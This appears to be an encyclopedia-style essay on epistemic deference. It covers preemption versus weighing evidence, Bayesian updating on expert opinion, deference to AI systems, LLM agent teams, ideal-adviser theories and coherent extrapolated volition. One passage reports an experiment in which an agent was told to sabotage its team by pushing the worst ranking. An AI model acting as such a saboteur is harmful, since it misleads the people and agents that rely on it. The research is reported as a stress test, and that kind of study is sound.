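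Lackey suggests policies that she thinks would beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. This can work if the novice knows some things much better than others. Suppose she feels certain about 5% of the questions and is right on 98% of those, but on only 58% of the rest. Her overall success rate is still 60%. If she overrules the authority only when she feels certain, her success rate rises from the 90% she would get by always deferring to 90.4%. But if she is right on only 85% of the questions she feels certain about, the same policy does slightly worse than constant deference.

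A defender of preemption can reply that the expert isn't an authority for her on questions she gets right 98% of the time. That reply preserves the principle, but she must then compare her reliability with his on each kind of question before she knows whether to defer.

Lackey also points out that always following the authority doesn't require preemption. Someone who weighs all her evidence, but finds that the authority's opinion always outweighs the rest, will be right as often as someone who preempts. So success rates on verdicts can't determine which account is correct.

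### When the answer seems absurd

Zagzebski considers a trusted physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If the patient has set aside all her own reasons, it is hard to see how she could reject this advice. Zagzebski replies that because the patient is more confident that the advice is wrong than that the physician is a good guide to her health, she may stop regarding him as an authority.

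Lackey objects that this is just weighing the evidence. She also thinks it doesn't help people in closed communities. Suppose a woman's pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If the community that taught her to trust him also shaped her other beliefs, the claim may not seem absurd enough to make her doubt him.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption in a more limited form. His argument is that an expert will normally have considered the layperson's evidence already, so if she adds it to his verdict, she will count it twice or replace his assessment of it with her own worse one. For this reason, he accepts that preemption fails if she has reason to believe any of the following:

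- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks
- the expert is relying on reasons from outside his own field
- the evidence permits more than one rational answer.

On this view, the expert's verdict replaces only the patient's reasons within his field. She can still argue that if doctors ever prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, she would have heard about it. Grundmann also discusses five friends splitting a bill of €242. If the one best at arithmetic says each owes €450, the others can reject his answer because one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill.

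Grundmann accepts that a patient with no access to outside information might have to believe the physician about the pills. He thinks this is tolerable because experts' absurd-sounding claims are often true. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap.

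The dispute continues. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* attacks the revised versions of preemption as well as the original. Grundmann has written a book defending preemption. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the book explains preemption in terms of higher-order evidence.

### An expert's opinion as data

Statisticians had a way of handling this before the philosophical debate began. Peter Morris in 1974, and Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown in 1979, treated the probability that an expert states as a piece of data, much like a reading from an instrument. Someone who hears the expert say *q* should ask how likely he was to say that if the claim *A* is true, and how likely if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

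new odds of *A* = old odds of *A* × P(he says *q* | *A*) / P(he says *q* | not *A*)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4.

Suppose an adviser has said "70%" for 20% of the events that happened and 5% of those that didn't. Hearing "70%" from her should multiply a listener's odds by 4. Someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 50%. Neither should adopt her 70%, which would be right only if the calculation gave that number.

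The formula also applies to the prescription for 4,000 pills an hour. Suppose the patient thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is the right treatment, and a one-in-a-million chance that a typing error would turn some other prescription into this one. After reading the prescription, she should think an error is about a thousand times more likely than the treatment being right. She doesn't need to decide whether her physician is still an authority to reach this conclusion.

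The hardest part is allowing for *shared information*. If the expert has already used some of the listener's evidence, his statement tells her less than it would tell a stranger. There is a simple formula for the case in which two people share a prior, both respond correctly to their evidence, and have some evidence in common. The evidence that only one of them has must also be independent of the other's, once we know the common evidence and whether the claim is true. Then

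combined odds = (her odds × his odds) / (odds on the shared evidence alone)

The next table applies it to some earlier examples.

| Example | Her credence | Expert's credence | Credence on shared evidence alone | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and expert with independent errors, who agree | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Geologist with a survey, colleague with a test that indicates oil | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
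| Family doctor, specialist with a positive test | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the specialist has read all the doctor's notes, so her odds cancel out and his credence replaces hers. Weighing the evidence therefore leads to preemption when the expert has already used everything the other person knows.

If the doctor forgot that he had read her notes, she would be far too confident. Suppose 10% of such patients have the infection, and her notes had raised this patient's probability to 0.30. If she treated the 10% as the only information they shared, the formula would give 0.88 instead of 0.66.

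Grundmann himself gives an example that fits this approach better than it fits preemption. He says that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, independently did a calculation and all got the same answer, their agreement would outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. Six laypeople who are each right 60% of the time would be enough, because their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 and the expert's answer multiplies them by only 9. Grundmann allows a layperson to use this evidence because it is about what people think, not about the calculation. But if she may count five other laypeople's answers, it is hard to see why she should ignore her own.

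### Deferring to AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether a person should let an AI system's answer replace her own reasons when the system is reliably better than she is. He concludes that she shouldn't, because he thinks AI makes three standard objections to preemption stronger:

- Users who can't see how a system reached its answer, but know that it is usually right, may wrongly assume that it has considered everything they know.
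- A system that also influences what people read can reinforce their trust in it, and it doesn't hesitate or show doubt in the ways that might warn them about a human expert.
- If a system gives no reasons, a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for its diagnosis has nothing to put in its place.

He recommends deferring by default to a system that has proved its superiority. He says users should withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area where the system has been tested, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have evidence the system may not have considered. He argues that having to stay alert for these exceptions would help human experts keep their skills. He thinks few current systems meet the standard, and that well-tested tools for reading medical images come closest.

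Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it is close to Grundmann's version of preemption, because the user adopts the system's answer whenever none of the exceptions applies. Lange's second objection also seems too strong for systems that state probabilities and explain their answers, since anyone can look for contradictions in their output. The first objection is more serious because, by the formula above, a user who wrongly believes that a system had access to her evidence will disregard it.

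His exception for disagreement is easy to apply when the systems are equally reliable. If two systems with independent errors are each right 90% of the time and give opposite answers, their answers cancel out, and the user is left with the view she held before consulting them.

### Is one's own starting point any better?

All of these calculations start from a prior. If the doctor starts at 0.30 and the specialist at 0.70 after reading the same notes, she needs a reason to start from her number instead of his.

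Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest only if the people involved meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. People complain when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager trusts his own judgement on an engineering question over that of better-qualified subordinates, but they often favour themselves in the same way. Cowen and Hanson cite surveys in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of the sociologists who responded expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

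In their example, John believes without evidence that he reasons better than Mary, but admits that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasoned better. His education or record might be a good reason to trust him more than her, but the fact that he is John is not, because it would not help anyone else predict which of them is right.

People can also ask where their priors came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives each person a "pre-prior", her beliefs about how she came to have her prior. He proves that if her prior is consistent with these beliefs, she must think it would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different too. But she must also think that other people's priors could vary independently of those chances. Two people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have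 the same prior.

Suppose the doctor starts at 0.30 only because of the medical school she attended, and the specialist starts at 0.70 because of his. If she thinks they could just as easily have attended each other's schools, and that this would not have changed whether the patient was infected, she has no good reason to prefer 0.30. If her school was in the patient's home region and taught her how common the infection is there, she does have a reason, but it is information she can give to the specialist.

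A forecaster who still disagrees with a target reasoner because their priors differ needs some reason to think that her upbringing and education were a better guide to the truth than whatever formed the target's prior. If she has none, the target's prior still isn't necessarily right, since its origin may have had no more to do with the truth than hers did. A compromise between the two priors might then be a better starting point than either.

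### If everyone defers

When people contribute to a group's opinion, adopting an expert's answer can make each of them more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 101 novices are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one expert who is right 90% of the time, each novice's accuracy rises to 90%, but the majority's falls to 90%, because every vote is now the expert's answer.

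If 100 people copy an expert's answer, anyone who doesn't know they copied will count one opinion as 101. People can prevent this by stating two numbers, one for what they think after deferring and one for what they would have thought on their own. Others can then combine the independent opinions without counting the expert's more than once.

Copied beliefs are also hard to keep up to date. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge is safe on the assumption that no lorry weighs more than 30 tonnes. A council official who remembers only that the bridge is safe won't realise that a new rule allowing 40-tonne lorries matters. In Lackey's example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer his questions. Lackey concludes that experts should act as advisers who explain their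 reasons, like expert witnesses giving evidence to a jury.

People can copy beliefs that an expert never had, because they often have to guess what she thinks from what she does. If a respected analyst keeps her shares in a company, her admirers may conclude that she expects the price to rise, when in fact a contract forbids her to sell. Others may then copy the admirers. The danger is greater with a reasoner that hasn't answered yet, because anyone who defers to it now is following somebody's guess about its opinion.

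This gives researchers and forecasters, whose job is to add information, a reason to keep working out their own answers, but it doesn't show that a patient should trust her own judgement over her surgeon's. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that overconfidence can be similarly useful, since scientists who are too optimistic about their projects may work harder and so advance knowledge.

### Teams of AI agents

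In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested how well groups of language models use their best member. Four agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or, in another task, a fire on a yacht. The researchers gave one agent the experts' reasoning. The team discussed the task for four rounds and then voted.

Even when the researchers told the teams who the expert was, the teams' errors on the two tasks were 82% and 59% larger than the expert's. Teams that weren't told did about as well, with errors 79% and 56% larger. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

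The models in these tasks were small and are now old. But Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert could be a different model for each question. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was | At least one member correct |
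|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's headline shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% compares teams that weren't told who the expert was with the last column, which no real team could expect to reach. Teams that were told did better than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers picked the expert for each question by checking which agent got it right, so a team could have come close to the last column by always adopting the expert's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest benchmark, these teams fell more than 11 points short of this.

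Transcripts of the ranking tasks suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained why a portable heater should not move up the list, and another agent proposed a position in between. On the moon task, the size of a team's shortfall correlated positively with how much its members compromised (0.55) and negatively with how much they deferred (−0.44). The pattern was similar but not statistically significant on the yacht task. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

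Preemption suits these ranking tasks well, because the expert had the official reasoning and the other agents had little to add. But compromise also protected the teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the result was hardly any worse. A team that always adopted the answer of the agent it thought was the expert would have no such protection if it chose the saboteur.

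### A predicted answer is not yet evidence

In the cases discussed so far, the better reasoner has already answered. Someone who has only predicted its answer from what she already knows has no new evidence, and so no reason to change her mind.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.60 in a claim and will later hear from an expert who is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of her own. She thinks the expert will probably say "yes", but she should not raise her credence on that basis, because the prediction comes from her own opinion. Actually hearing "yes" would take her to 0.93. If she moved there on the prediction alone, she could then predict a "yes" even more confidently and move to 0.99, counting her own opinion as new evidence each time.

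Calculated correctly, her probability stays at 0.60, for the same reason that the family doctor's stayed at 0.30. The probability that he will say yes is only 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58, and a "no" would lower hers to 0.14.

The geologist would likewise be wrong to move from 0.80 to the 0.69 she expects of her colleague, who hasn't seen her survey.

Trying to predict what a better reasoner would conclude can still lead someone to change her mind for good reasons. She may think of an objection that the target would raise and find it convincing. The objection itself then changes her mind, and it would be just as good if she had thought of it some other way. Or she may notice that her prediction differs from her own opinion, and be unable to explain the difference by evidence the target will lack or by the target's bias or self-doubt. She has then made a mistake, which could be in either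 the prediction or her opinion.

New information about the target, by contrast, can be evidence. A patient who learns that the surgeon's secretary has booked an operating theatre knows more about what the surgeon thinks, and can update on it before hearing the surgeon's opinion. Other people's predictions can also be evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the expert will say yes at 58%, and well-informed traders put it at 80%. The traders may know something about the claim that she doesn't, or they may only know something about the expert's habits. She should raise her credence in the claim only to the extent that she thinks they know something about the claim.

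## What if the reasoner is imaginary or idealised?

In the medical and geological examples, the target would eventually give an answer, but some targets never will. For example, people ask what they would think about eating meat after unlimited reflection, or what a perfectly informed and impartial judge would say about a war. These questions never resolve, so no scoring rule can reward a good forecast.

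There may also be no single answer to what an idealised reasoner would conclude. "Myself after unlimited reflection" describes many possible reasoners, because the reflection could go in many ways, and they may disagree. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance that she would give up meat after such reflection could be 70% sure that every version of her would, or sure that 70% of the versions would. The difference hardly matters with a real judge, such as an AGI of the kind Gooen proposed, because the judge gives only one ruling, and that ruling settles the question however strange it is.

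### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have imagined such reasoners mainly to explain what is good for a person. *Ideal-adviser* theories appeal to what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to do. The adviser is fully informed because the actual person may want to drink from a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. The theories use what the adviser would want for the actual person because what the adviser would want for herself can be different. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of a film-goer who, if fully informed, would not want to look up when the film starts, since she would already know.

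The idea of informed desire goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith extended the approach to all reasons for action. As Baker explains in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Smith holds that a person has most reason to do something because her omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do it or advise it.

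On these theories, a thing is good because the ideal adviser prefers it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, contrasts this with telling the time, where the ideal judge is whoever's judgement matches the actual time. Van Nostrand's forecasters could research a historical claim and expect her to find the same facts. Someone predicting an ideal adviser's preference has no such independent fact to look for, so the prediction depends on exactly how the idealisation works.

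### Can the adviser compare the lives it knows?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". Muehlhauser and his co-author summarise four of his objections:

- People's outlooks change, so a person has one ideal adviser at 20 and another at 60, and the two may give conflicting advice.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook is unlike living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it.
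- This procedure might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to perfection might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviews. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes one's tastes, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people would care what such an adviser wanted for them, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

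Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. They might not apply to an adviser who knew everything the person being advised was capable of knowing. Such an adviser would also be easier to predict, because it would be more like that person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, questioned whether living a life is the right way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but that is no reason to give him any. He also suggested that the fourth objection arises because people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An adviser that judged outcomes directly, rather than as losses from its own position, would not have this bias against ordinary lives. His heroin example is convincing, but someone must still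 decide which experiences would inform the adviser and which would corrupt it.

Muehlhauser and his co-author consider replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of the person, who have developed in different ways, vote and trade with each other. This avoids the need for amnesia, but voting doesn't always produce one answer. Suppose three versions of someone rank three careers:

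| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | Music | Medicine | Farming |
| Aged 40 | Medicine | Farming | Music |
| Aged 60 | Farming | Music | Medicine |

Two of the three prefer music to medicine, two prefer medicine to farming, and two prefer farming to music. If they vote on two careers and then put the winner against the third, the career left out of the first vote always wins. A forecaster would have to know the order of voting as well as the members' views to predict the parliament's decision. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) discusses the same difficulty for theories on which moral facts depend on a community of ideal advisers.

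### The order of learning

The order of learning makes no difference to a reasoner who updates by conditionalization. The specialist would have reached the same credence whether he read the family doctor's notes before or after seeing the test result. But order may matter for values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this may regard the novel as brainwashing, though she knows that after reading it she would regard it as a revelation. If she read a good defence of altruism first, the novel might not change her values, so two versions of her could read the same books in a different order and end up with opposite values.

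She can therefore predict how the novel would affect her and still be unable to say what her ideal self would value, because nothing determines which book her ideal self reads first. She could choose the order she now prefers, but her present preferences may be confused or mistaken. Using her idealised preferences to choose the order is circular. Carlsmith compares it to choosing the best voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help much, since a successfully brainwashed person could also approve of the brainwashing.

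A forecaster can still be confident about a conclusion that nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would reach, even if she can't say which way is right. Carlsmith, for example, thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to producing helium or eating bricks.

### An adviser who knows its own choices

Smith's adviser has a further problem, because an omniscient being would know what it was going to do. Baker argues as follows:

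1. Someone who is already certain that she will do something, on grounds other than her own deliberation, can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some possible action.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything she will do, on grounds such as the state of her brain and the laws of nature.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. The wording of the first premise allows for two ordinary cases. Someone who has decided to mow the lawn knows that she will mow it, but she knows this because she deliberated. Someone else may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline and still think about whether to finish it, because she might surprise herself this time, a doubt that an omniscient agent doesn't have.

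A critic could object that someone who *will* do something doesn't *have to* do it. Baker replies that a rational agent can't decide against what she is certain she will do unless she gives up the certainty, and that an omniscient agent can't give it up, so the alternatives are closed to her. A critic could also say that a perfect agent would act well without deliberating, but then Smith would need another account of what makes the agent's desires rational. If they are rational because they would survive critical reflection, the account relies on deliberation again. If they only have to survive exposure to the facts, it is unclear why the changes those facts cause would count as improvements.

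Baker argues against theories that explain all reasons for action, and he leaves open whether his argument also works against Railton's account of a person's good. An obvious repair to these theories is to make the adviser ignorant of its own choices. Smith can't easily justify this by calling such knowledge irrelevant, because he is trying to explain what counts in favour of an action in terms of what the adviser would choose. A forecaster isn't trying to explain reasons, so she can ask about a reasoner who knows a great deal but not its own future answers or anything that would reveal them.

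### Superintelligence and extrapolated volition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a *principle of epistemic deference*, under which we should defer to a future superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible" because its beliefs would be "(probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true". He applied this to values as well as facts. Since we may not know what we truly want or what is morally right, he suggested delegating some of the work of finding out to the superintelligence.

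If a superintelligence is asked what *we* would want on reflection, it has to predict the conclusions of an imaginary, improved version of us. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving an AI this task. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured further together. The definition counts only wishes on which the extrapolated people converge, and it requires the extrapolation to be done the way people would want.

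In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would obviously choose B if he knew. For harder cases, Yudkowsky introduced three quantities:

- *Spread* is the extent to which the extrapolated wish is unpredictable. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
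- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now.

Yudkowsky's term "spread" covers both meanings of the 70% in the question about eating meat. It includes chance events that would send a person's development in different directions, and facts that are already settled but that the AI doesn't know or can't calculate. More computing power could reduce the second kind of spread but not the first.

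He wanted the AI to need much more agreement before steering people towards something than before protecting them from a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying it. He soon had doubts about building these rules into the AI from the start. He also thought that an AI facing too much spread and muddle should consult a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

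Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the requirement that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but disagree about much else. Muehlhauser and his co-author add that Yudkowsky's proposal can tolerate vagueness that might ruin an ideal-adviser theory, because it only has to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is good, not define it.

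### When the judge is too far away

Gooen connected his own proposal to extrapolated volition. He thought that just as it might be dangerous to extrapolate people's wishes too far, a judge might be "too smart" for questions framed by less intelligent beings. In an extreme example, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why, and offers only an analogy with abstract jazz. Carlsmith would choose a world of happy puppies, but the other self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

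For factual questions, the distance need not matter much. A judge's credence of 0.93 is useful even if nobody can follow the reasoning, provided the judge has a good record on similar questions. A question that rests on a false assumption is harder to deal with. Chemists in 1750 might have asked a future judge how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a lump of charcoal contained. A modern chemist would tell them that phlogiston doesn't exist. That would be about the most useful answer they could get, but a forecasting contest that accepted only positive weights would have to cancel the question. Organisers can prepare for this by letting forecasters predict that the judge will reject the question.

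For questions of value, they could choose a nearer target, such as what the people who framed the question would conclude after a year of study with the judge's help. This is roughly what Yudkowsky calls medium distance, where a conclusion seems obvious to a person only after long education and argument. He advises people trying to help a friend to go no further than the friend would readily agree to. A nearer target is easier to predict and its answers are easier to use, but those answers will contain more of the framers' mistakes.

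### Three questions compared

Either it rained in London on the day Julius Caesar was murdered or it didn't, although probably no record survives. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the truth as the opinion that inquirers would ultimately reach. According to Erraticus' *Why We Won't Ever Arrive at Truth* (2023), Peirce was describing the aim of inquiry, not predicting that anyone would achieve it.

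A forecaster's prediction depends on which idealised reasoner she is asked about. Suppose it rains in London on 40% of March days, and the question is whether it rained there on a particular March day for which no weather record survives. A reasoner who knew every past event would have a credence of either 0 or 1 in rain, and the forecaster could only give a 40% chance that it was 1. A reasoner who reflected forever on the surviving evidence would have a credence of about 0.4, which the forecaster can predict almost exactly. When the evidence is mixed and reasonable priors differ, the second reasoner's credence is undefined until someone specifies its prior.

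Every reasoner who calculates correctly for long enough will give the same answer to whether a particular 100-digit number is prime, whatever its values and whatever it learned first. This makes mathematics the best case for predicting an idealised reasoner, and a forecaster's own credence that the number is prime is the right forecast of whether the reasoner would conclude that it is. The continuum hypothesis is one exception. It is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. An ideal mathematician's conclusion about it therefore depends on which further axioms, if any, she would accept.

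The question of whether it is wrong to eat meat resembles the one about the prime if there is a moral truth that every careful reasoner would eventually find. Smith expects something close to this, since he thinks the desires of fully rational people would converge. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith gives no adequate reason to believe they would.

Rational people's desires can converge despite differences of taste, since someone who prefers beer can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the wine bar. But people also have *ideals*, which they want to live up to even in situations where they would no longer care about them. Most people who oppose cruelty want not to be cruel even in a situation where they would enjoy it. Some people feel the same way about dressing fashionably, while others treat fashion as a matter of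 taste. For desires to converge fully, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are ideals, and then on the ideals themselves. Sobel doesn't prove that they would disagree. Yudkowsky, whose proposal would benefit from such agreement, thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory.

A forecaster can allow for uncertainty about whether all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same view. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they do on the question of eating meat, and that if they do, there is an 80% chance the view is that eating it is wrong. If they don't, she expects 60% of them to lead to that view. The probability that a randomly chosen way of reflecting would lead her to call it wrong is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, but the probability that every way would is only 0.40. She should report both numbers, because 0.70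 alone doesn't show how likely it is that the question has no fixed answer.

She may expect nearly all versions to agree on some ethical questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, which makes the answer fixed enough to predict. For contested questions, organisers can get a single answer by naming a procedure, such as a vote among fifty philosophers after a year of study. They could then score forecasters on how well they predict the vote, though a different panel or reading list might have produced the opposite result.
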